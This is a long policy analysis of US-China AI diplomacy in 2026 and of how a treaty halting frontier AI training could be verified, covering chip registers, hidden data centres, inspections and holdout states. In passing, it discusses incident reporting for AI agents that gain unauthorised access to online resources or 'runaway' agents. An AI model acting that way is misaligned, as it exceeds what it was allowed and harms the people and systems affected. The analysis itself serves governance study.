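In early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments both seemed willing to warn each other about AI accidents and to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. Neither had offered to limit its own AI development. A leader's speech is weak evidence of what his government would agree to, because he risks almost nothing by giving it. A signature is slightly stronger evidence, because other governments can complain if he breaks his word, although the AI declarations that both countries have signed are not legally binding. The strongest evidence is a government giving something up, for instance by making its own companies stop a training run.

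### Chinese speeches and signatures

Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted early-warning and emergency systems, and a global framework based on consensus. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

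These quotations come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the institute that drafted the treaty for a halt. MIRI's plan cannot work without China, so MIRI has a reason to leave out discouraging statements. The quotations do show that senior Chinese officials take loss of control seriously enough to discuss it in public, but none of the officials in the memo proposed a pause or a limit on training. Yi Zeng, who did sign a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, is a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and does not make policy.

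Two of the documents MIRI cites also contain much less promising passages. MIRI dates China's willingness to engage from a 2017 development plan, but that plan also set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. MIRI quotes China's support for an international institution within the UN framework from the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In the same text, Beijing objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. American chip controls are the obvious target, so Beijing would probably raise them in any serious negotiation.

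China added to these proposals in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, partly to help developing countries. Neither proposal included a limit on training. Both would give Beijing more influence over international rules without slowing its companies, so they are weak evidence that it would accept restraint.

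Neither country's record of signing declarations is consistent.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (November 2023) | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI (September 2024) | Did not sign | Endorsed |
| Biden and Xi on AI and nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris summit statement on AI (February 2025) | Signed | Refused |

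China's refusal to sign the blueprint in Seoul was probably less serious than it looks. According to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), the blueprint stated that humans must stay in control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Xi accepted nearly the same principle with Joe Biden two months later, so he probably didn't object to the principle itself. Beijing may have disliked the parts of the blueprint that covered other military uses of AI, or preferred to make the promise directly to Washington. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

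### How Beijing restrains its own companies

China has regulated generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer it to the public must control what their models say, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Compliance takes time and money, which shows that Beijing will accept some commercial losses for a purpose it cares about, though much of that purpose is political control. The rules also exempt research on models that are not offered to the public, so a developer could train a dangerous model in private without breaking them.

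Beijing could stop its companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, two days before what would have been the largest share sale in history. An American administration that tried something similar with OpenAI would probably face months in court. If Xi and Trump signed a limit on training, Xi would have less trouble imposing it on his country's leading companies, although local Chinese officials might still protect a developer that brought their region jobs and prestige.

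China has also been building institutions that could eventually help with an agreement. The government began work on a general AI law in mid-2023, and in 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for an AI security oversight system. The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It would give foreign experts someone to talk to, but it has no power to stop a training run.

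### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They wrote some time after July 2025, and make three main points:

- Most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is imminent. They see today's methods as promising but probably inadequate.
- The top leaders have never made AGI a national target. They want AI to raise productivity and help China move away from low-cost exports, and their AI+ Initiative promotes its use throughout the economy.
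- Nobody has found signs of a huge state project comparable to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

In their view the race to AGI is between American companies, which use China as an excuse to resist regulation.

Others in Washington disagree, including the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended an American AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The best argument for their view is that a country can race to build AGI without a national target. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier as private companies, and DeepSeek and Alibaba also say they want to build AGI. A state that supplies such companies with cheap electricity, data and domestic chips helps them do that, even if its planning documents emphasise other things. China's shortage of chips could also explain why it has no programme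 on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

The two sides are partly describing different people, since Chinese officials may mostly want AI in factories and hospitals while some Chinese companies pursue AGI. The best evidence about the officials is that they kept most of Nvidia's H200 chips out of China in 2026, which suggests that they do not expect AGI soon and supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view. But their article predates Moonshot's Kimi K3 and most of the American accidents of 2026, either of which could have changed the officials' minds. A secret state programme might also leave little public evidence.

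If they are right, the implications for a treaty are mixed. A government that sees AGI as a distant prospect loses little by promising not to build it. MIRI's draft would let Chinese companies keep using their existing models, so most of the work of spreading AI through the economy could continue. But such a government also has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to prevent a danger it considers remote.

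In the previous section's two-player example, racing alone was worth 4 points and mutual restraint 3, so restraint was stable only if the risk of catastrophe was at least 25%. If Beijing cared less about winning and valued racing alone at 3.2 points, the threshold would fall to about 6%, because 3.2 × (1 − 0.0625) = 3. A Chinese government that put the risk at 10% would then prefer mutual restraint, if it trusted Washington to hold back too. American talk of a winner who dominates the world could make a deal harder to reach by raising the value Beijing places on winning.

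### American statements, costs and divisions

Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". Taken literally, his position rules out letting an international body cap training runs. It leaves room for a bargain directly with Xi, the kind of diplomacy he prefers. Beijing says it wants rules made through the United Nations, so the two governments might struggle to agree on a forum even if they agreed on the limits.

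The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September is weak evidence of whether he would accept a treaty, since the government gave up nothing by signing it. The accord could still be useful later, because the promised audits might uncover the kind of incident that Washington would need to report to Beijing.

Washington has accepted lost sales for Nvidia to slow China down with chip controls, which it tightened again three days before Trump met Xi in November. It has accepted no comparable loss to slow American developers. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were the companies' own decisions. They show that some American executives will give up time for safety, which neither government has done.

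The administration was also divided over how tightly to restrict chips. Scott Bessent had spoken publicly of differences with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. On 20 November he played them down, telling CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to AsiaOne. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

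These divisions matter because access to chips is probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing in return for limits on training. Offering more H200s would achieve little, since Beijing was already rejecting them. Permission to rent advanced chips abroad, or to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, would be worth far more to Beijing. But it would also help Chinese developers catch up if the deal collapsed, so an administration that cannot agree on its current controls would find it very hard to relax them in exchange for a promise to limit training.

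Congress may become more interested in limiting AI after Democrats won control of it in the November midterm elections. Later that month Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called for lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of something 1,000 times smarter than they are. But her position was not party policy, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto. A formal treaty also needs two thirds of the Senate. Trump could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement with Xi, but a later president could abandon it just as easily, and Beijing would presumably offer less for a promise that might last only until January 2029.

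### May to September: a dialogue and an incident channel

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. The first meeting was in Beijing, during Trump's visit from 13 to 15 May. Relations over AI were already tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade-war truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Those aims, as well as any fear of AI, could affect whether China makes concessions on AI.

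The leaders discussed AI in May, but it is unclear what they settled. A centre at Fudan University wrote that the summit had helped bring the subject into "a more pragmatic framework". According to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said in July that China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI, but he did not say what it was.

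Xi's visit to Washington in late September produced more definite plans. The weekend before, Bessent had focused on an incident channel in talks with Chinese officials. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

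Beijing's statement of 26 September instead used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the new term, which does not mean Beijing adopted it. In China's account of the talks, as described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could "continue" an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. The Biden administration had held a round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, so the dialogue was less new than the American announcement suggested.

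The two governments agreed on the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the announcement to both of them, along with a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel is therefore the firmest result of the year's talks on AI, though it was still vague compared with what the leaders agreed on trade. China promised to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to the White House summary reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Anyone can check whether China keeps that promise, but not whether either country is using the incident channel properly, because they have not published a definition of an incident.

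Experts who spoke to VOA differed on which AI incidents one government should have to report to the other. Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the July attack on Hugging Face under Triolo's rule, but perhaps not under Chan's. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would also distinguish research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and would want threats to nuclear command systems reported quickly to both leaders.

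Triolo pointed out that each government first needs to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on a warning it never receives. The two sides then need a common threshold and technical staff to run the channel. He thought the channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged. An American company might reasonably worry that a report about its runaway agent would help a Chinese competitor or hacker.

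### November: Shenzhen and an unconfirmed promise

In September, the two governments set a November deadline for the next round of their dialogue. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, links to an 11 November report that the US Treasury Secretary had announced the launch of a new AI dialogue with China. If officials had met by then, they kept to the timetable. But the launch may have been only an announcement, and it is not independent evidence that the two governments had agreed on anything.

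Five days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi still held the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. This suggests that talks on AI can continue despite new chip controls, though Xi also had trade and Taiwan to discuss and was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that he wanted to go well.

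The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but his wording could describe at least two different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. An automatic air-defence system that shoots down an incoming missile would break the first promise but not the second. The difference would matter to both armed forces, which use such systems because people react too slowly.

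Beijing has not publicly confirmed either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website, reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

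Bessent probably did not invent the agreement. It fits what Xi told Biden in 2024 and has since said about human control, and Beijing could have contradicted Bessent if he had misrepresented it. But Bessent presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, so he had a reason to make a friendly exchange sound like a firm commitment. A drafter should treat the promise as an American account of a conversation until Beijing repeats it in its own words.

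Even a confirmed promise would conflict with what some officers want. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. A commander who has to wait for human approval loses some of that speed and would be most tempted to stop waiting during a war. Liao wants governments to work out in advance concrete cases in which an AI error could start or escalate a conflict.

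### What each government would probably accept

By early December the two governments had not agreed to any limits on training or any inspections. Based on the statements and talks above, the table gives rough judgements about which measures each government would accept over the next year or two.

| Measure | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
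| Human control of major military decisions | Likely, but not confirmed | Agreed, by Bessent's account |
| A shared definition of an incident | Likely, if reports reveal little about its companies | Likely, on the same condition |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Unlikely without some relief from chip controls | Unlikely under Trump |
| Limits on training, with inspections | Very unlikely | Very unlikely under Trump |

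Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing. He thinks talks can still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

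Governments have sometimes moved faster than this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline on 20 June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders the previous autumn. The AI accidents of 2026 have not yet frightened Trump or Xi enough for either to offer a limit on his own country's companies. A much worse accident might, although it could also convince one government that the other had attacked it.

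The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, where Trump expects to hold his fourth meeting with Xi since May, according to an Associated Press report in Dnews, *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. The leaders will have to divide their attention between AI and trade, because their tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A joint text on military decisions would require little sacrifice from either leader and would settle whether Beijing shares Bessent's understanding of what Xi agreed to. An offer by either leader to delay even one of his own country's training runs would be much stronger evidence that he might sign a limit on AGI.

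## Checking compliance between rivals

With the methods available in 2026, inspectors could probably stop any data centre they knew about from training a frontier model, at least by having it switched off. But neither government could be sure that the other had no secret data centres, and both would struggle to detect a few researchers working on a better algorithm.

Checking a limit on AI training requires knowing where the chips are, what they are being used for and what AI researchers are working on. A gap in one of these undermines the others. Careful inspection of declared sites achieves little if the other country has a large secret one, and a small secret site becomes more dangerous whenever researchers find a way to train models with less compute.

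### How likely detection has to be

In the earlier two-player example, each country got 3 points from mutual restraint, 4 from racing alone and 2 from a two-sided race, and any race ended in catastrophe with probability *r*. Now suppose that if one country cheats, the other detects it in time with probability *d* and then races too. Ignoring catastrophe, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*. The risk of catastrophe reduces this to (1 − *r*)(4 − 2*d*), so restraint is stable if that value is no more than 3.

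If *r* is zero, *d* has to be at least one half. If *r* is 10%, *d* only has to be at least one third. The next table adds a case in which racing alone is worth 8 points, and another in which sanctions reduce the payoff for a cheat who gets caught from 2 points to 1.

| Risk of catastrophe (*r*) | Detection needed in the original example | If racing alone is worth 8 | If a cheat who gets caught receives 1 |
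|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 83% | 33% |
| 10% | 33% | 78% | 22% |
| 20% | 13% | 71% | 8% |

A government that expects the winner to dominate the world is much harder to deter from cheating than one that expects a modest advantage. Combining detection methods can help. Two independent methods that each detect cheating 20% of the time will together detect it 36% of the time, which is enough in the original example if *r* is 10%. The combined rate may be lower if a state that can fool one method is also good at fooling the other.

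Cheating has to be detected early enough for the country that kept its promise to restart without losing its position. If the United States paused with a seven-month lead, a secret Chinese project would catch up in seven months at full speed, or 14 at half speed. Since a large training run can take three months, the United States would need convincing evidence within about four months in the first case and 11 in the second.

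China would have no such margin, because a secret American project would start in the lead and extend it from the first day. China therefore has good reason to want stricter inspections in the United States than the United States needs in China.

### MIRI's inspection scheme

Under MIRI's draft, each member would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list each cluster's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, with updates at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since Scher and colleagues themselves expect finding the smallest clusters to take two years.

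The chips would sit in declared data centres, where inspectors could watch them continuously. If the inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort, and the treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to both countries.

A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approved it, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although nobody has ever requested one.

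Other states could still learn something from a veto. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that they could treat a refusal to cooperate as presumptive evidence of a violation, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation. The study, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, drew on 18 expert interviews and examined how states could check the use of thousands of chips over several months. The table combines its findings with MIRI's.

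| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | Readiness in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Mismatches between declared chips and sales records | Smuggled chips and old ones that nobody traced | Needs laws and staff more than new technology |
| Declared data centres | Chips that owners add, remove or swap at known sites | Undeclared sites | Possible now for large sites; owners of small clusters would have to move them |
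| Inspectors and cameras | Hidden machines, and chips running when they should be off | What the software is doing | Available, with nuclear and missile precedents |
| On-chip monitoring | Forbidden work, in the greatest detail | Work hidden by tampering with the chip | Two to five years of development, by a late 2025 estimate |
| Network taps and power meters | Work that doesn't match the operator's declaration | Well-disguised work | Needs development, but could be added to some existing chips |
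| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Skilled liars and frightened witnesses | Available |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams | Available, if states protect the informants |
| National intelligence | Large sites, suspicious purchases and hiring | Small or well-hidden sites | In use for other purposes |

### Finding hidden chips

Finding secret data centres is probably the hardest problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI hardware and finds that they pay more attention to supervising known chips than to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

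Smaller data centres are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

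That is a single test, and intelligence agencies may do better, but none of those operators were trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

The next table shows how quickly hidden clusters could train a model. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that the cheater chooses a faster, less precise number format, which makes training about 2.5 times as fast as in the earlier estimates for Europe. The Astra-sized run is again assumed to need 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

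| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP | Time for an Astra-sized run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years |

As long as training takes as much computing power as it does now, a government that wants to prevent another Astra mainly has to find clusters of well over 10,000 chips. Existing methods can find these unless the owner hides them well. MIRI's much lower limit is far harder to check, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed it in less than two weeks.

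Even the first task would get harder as the compute needed to train a given ability fell. If it kept falling threefold a year, then after two years 10,000 hidden chips could match Astra in about two months. A cluster of 1,000 would take about 21 months, only slightly longer than 10,000 would take now.

A cheat would also need untracked chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China.

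New chips should be easier to track, because a few companies dominate the most difficult stages of production. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to a declared site, but the count would have to be extremely accurate. If inspectors lost track of 1% of the output that Epoch forecast for 2026, they would miss 230,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia and 8,800 from Huawei. The missing chips might be spread among hundreds of buyers, but Beijing would find that hard to confirm. Washington would want inspectors inside Chinese chip factories, because an agreement that relied on Taiwan's TSMC alone would not cover them.

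### Telling what known chips are doing

At a declared site, the inspectors' main task is to distinguish training from running existing models. They could limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group works on its own data and then exchanges large updates with the others, whereas chips that answer users' questions exchange much less. Slow connections would therefore severely slow training without affecting most ordinary use. The limit would stop working if developers learned to train well over slow connections, so MIRI proposes banning research on such methods.

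Inspectors could also require operators to declare each computing job, and then rerun small parts of it on computers that both countries trust. Power meters would help them check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the site could have done.

Chips that kept a tamper-proof record of their computations would provide the most information. But their owner might be a state with excellent engineers and years to take them apart, and current chips are not secure enough to withstand that. Baker and colleagues think each of their six methods could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. For now, they expect a determined state could get around the on-chip and network methods.

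*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, is more optimistic. It concludes that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon, given enough political will and some help from the countries under inspection. The two assessments are compatible if governments accept crude methods. An inspector who can't tell what a chip is doing can still confirm that it is powered off. At known sites, better monitoring would mostly save money by letting companies keep using chips they would otherwise have to turn off.

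Checking how chips are used would become essential if existing models were good enough to do AI research, since the same chips could be used to answer customers' questions or to design a better training method. Companies already use automated filters to look for forbidden requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. They could easily add AI research to the list, but would find it hard to prove to a foreign government that the filter covers every chip.

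### Research that needs few chips

Researchers may not need a data centre to make advances in AI. One study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. They are also too small to be included in MIRI's register.

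He has several replies to the objection that MIRI's proposed research ban would be unenforceable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Inspectors could also review training code at declared sites for unfamiliar methods, so a cheat would need a large secret cluster to make full use of a secret discovery.

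The law would discourage many people too. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its old pace, a ninefold fall in training costs would take 20 years instead of two. This calculation is hopeful, because the remaining researchers might pick the most promising ideas, and a government's own laws would not deter it from running a secret programme.

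The law would do even less to slow AI systems that can do the research themselves, since they don't resign, attend conferences or talk to journalists. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, inspectors will soon learn much less from counting human researchers than they do now.

As long as projects still need people, former colleagues may be the best source of evidence. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective at exposing secret projects. His model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would offer informants and their families asylum but no cash rewards, which might look like paying citizens to betray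 their country.

Both ideas would probably work better in California than in a Chinese military laboratory. An engineer at the Chinese laboratory would have to believe that Beijing would let his family leave. Interviews have a similar weakness, because the draft lets officials from the researcher's own country sit in. The officials are meant to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers, but a frightened researcher would be unlikely to speak freely in front of them.

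### Inspections that expose secrets

MIRI's scheme would give each government a map of the other's large clusters, which would be useful to anyone planning sabotage. The inspectors who review medium-sized training runs would not be allowed to take storage devices away, but they could still remember a valuable training method if it were simple enough.

Automated review might reduce this problem. A program that both countries had approved could search a company's code and report only whether it had found a violation. But the inspectors would need to know that the approved program had examined all the code, and that nobody had tricked it. Scher acknowledges both difficulties. A long halt would also make some secrets less valuable, because a rival that stole a training method could not legally use it at scale, though it could still save the method in case the agreement collapsed.

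Military computers are harder to check. The draft would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic monitoring there. Neither country's armed forces would be likely to accept anything stricter. Yet a government that wanted to hide a forbidden project would naturally put it on a military base, and automatic monitoring is the least developed part of the scheme.

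### Missiles and germs

The best precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. Inspectors constantly watched the gates of former missile factories. They could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles big enough to carry a missile, but they could not go inside the plants, so each side kept most of its industrial secrets. The inspections ended after 13 years, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

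The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. If a rival were seven months behind in developing AGI, a warning that slow would come too late to be useful.

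A large training run resembles missile production in some ways, since it needs big facilities and equipment that few companies can make. AI research is more like biology, where a small laboratory can do important work and knowledge that could help make weapons also has peaceful uses. Inspections like those of the INF Treaty are therefore likely to work much better for limits on large training runs than for a ban on research.

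Even the comparison with missiles is limited. In his 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher noted that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI and sell it for ordinary purposes. Like Max Tegmark, he thinks that an AI nobody could control would harm whoever built it, but this danger would deter only a government that shared his view.

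Small violations also matter more with AGI than with nuclear weapons. A dozen hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of nuclear warheads, but one hidden AGI might. A one-in-three chance of detection could be enough to deter a government that reasoned as in the two-player example, but if that government cheated anyway, it would probably go undetected.

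## Bringing in other states and dealing with holdouts

An agreement to halt frontier AI could begin with just the United States and China, but it would need the states that supply chips almost at once. Within a few years it would need nearly every state with a sizeable data centre, because better algorithms let a holdout do more with the chips it has.

### Two members, six or nearly all

The argument for a two-country deal is that the United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and their developers released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, against 13 from everywhere else, according to ECFR's *Capability club*. But the remaining 10% of capacity is enough to be dangerous. If South Korea received the 260,000 Nvidia chips announced in 2025 and used them all in one training run, it could reach the 5 × 10^26 FLOP assumed for GPT-6 Astra in about three weeks.

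Adding Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would let the members stop selling new chips to outsiders. But outsiders could still use the chips they already had, and some, such as the Gulf states, have bought a lot.

Near-universal membership would cover those chips too and leave AI researchers with few places to continue forbidden work. But a treaty that waits for everyone gives each state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states with nuclear reactors ratify it. The United States, China and India are among those that have not, so it has never entered into force. A drafter would do better to start with two or six members and add others, as MIRI proposes.

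### What the chip-supplying states control

| State | What its companies supply | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips | Older machines, which are slower and waste more chips |
| Taiwan | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors | Samsung and Intel, in much smaller volumes |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory | Micron, an American company, and a small Chinese supply |
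| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive coating for wafers, and nearly all the machines that apply it for EUV | Very few |

Any of these states could weaken a chip embargo by refusing to join it. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China in 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell many of theirs until their own governments imposed controls in 2023. But the Dutch also depend on the United States, because ASML gets the light sources for its EUV machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. The US government could therefore stop ASML's production about as easily as the Dutch government could.

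Under MIRI's draft agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues, any sale of chipmaking equipment between members would need the consent of both the United States and China, so China could block the sale of a Dutch machine to Taiwan. The two powers could also cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. Suppliers would have good reason to demand seats on the Executive Council in return for accepting these limits. The draft lets the council add members, but each new member would get a veto. Giving suppliers a vote only on chip production might be a reasonable compromise.

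Scher and colleagues suggest basing an arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories on the one already used for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Beijing has tolerated that arrangement for decades, so it might accept a similar one for chip factories.

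### MIRI's case for incomplete membership

The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that a halt without worldwide membership can't remove the danger entirely. It argues that a coalition could still make a forbidden project slow, visible and likely to fail by controlling three things:

- **Chips.** Members would sell none to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete.
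- **Factories.** If China, the United States and their close allies all belonged, an outsider would have to rebuild the whole supply chain alone. China has been trying to do that for years with far more money than any likely holdout.
- **Cloud access.** Inspectors would monitor members' data centres, so an outsider could not rent chips there for a forbidden training run.

Members would also forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere. The coalition would pay former AI developers to work on safer projects, making it more expensive for a holdout to hire them. States that joined would get access to the coalition's computers, and poorer ones would get technical help. Members would refuse to import AI services from states that stayed out.

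The team acknowledges that someone would have to pay to monitor states outside the agreement, that members might secretly move research to those states, and that a few top researchers who emigrated there could make a big difference. Companies in a holdout state would also avoid the cost of compliance and could undercut their competitors. The worst problem is that the cautious states would stop developing AGI while less cautious ones could continue.

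The argument also depends on China being a member. If China stayed out, Huawei could sell chips to other holdouts, and the coalition would control much less of the supply.

### How long a holdout would need

A holdout with only the 16 H100s that the draft lets people keep without monitoring would have about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, it would need two years to reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 years for a run the size of Astra's.

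A holdout could exceed the limit on post-training much sooner, by downloading an open model and training it further. The limit for members is 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips would reach in 73 days. The model would have to be fairly small, because the 16 chips have only 1.28 terabytes of memory in total.

Better algorithms would also help a holdout that was willing to wait. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a training run that would take *T* years today will take *T*/3^*t* years if it starts *t* years from now. The holdout finishes soonest if it waits until the run would take about 11 months. Before that point, each month of waiting shortens the run by more than a month.

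The table shows the shortest time to match Astra, including the wait.

| H100s available to the holdout | No better algorithms | Compute needed falls threefold a year | Algorithms improve at a tenth of that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000 years | 7.3 years | 52 years |
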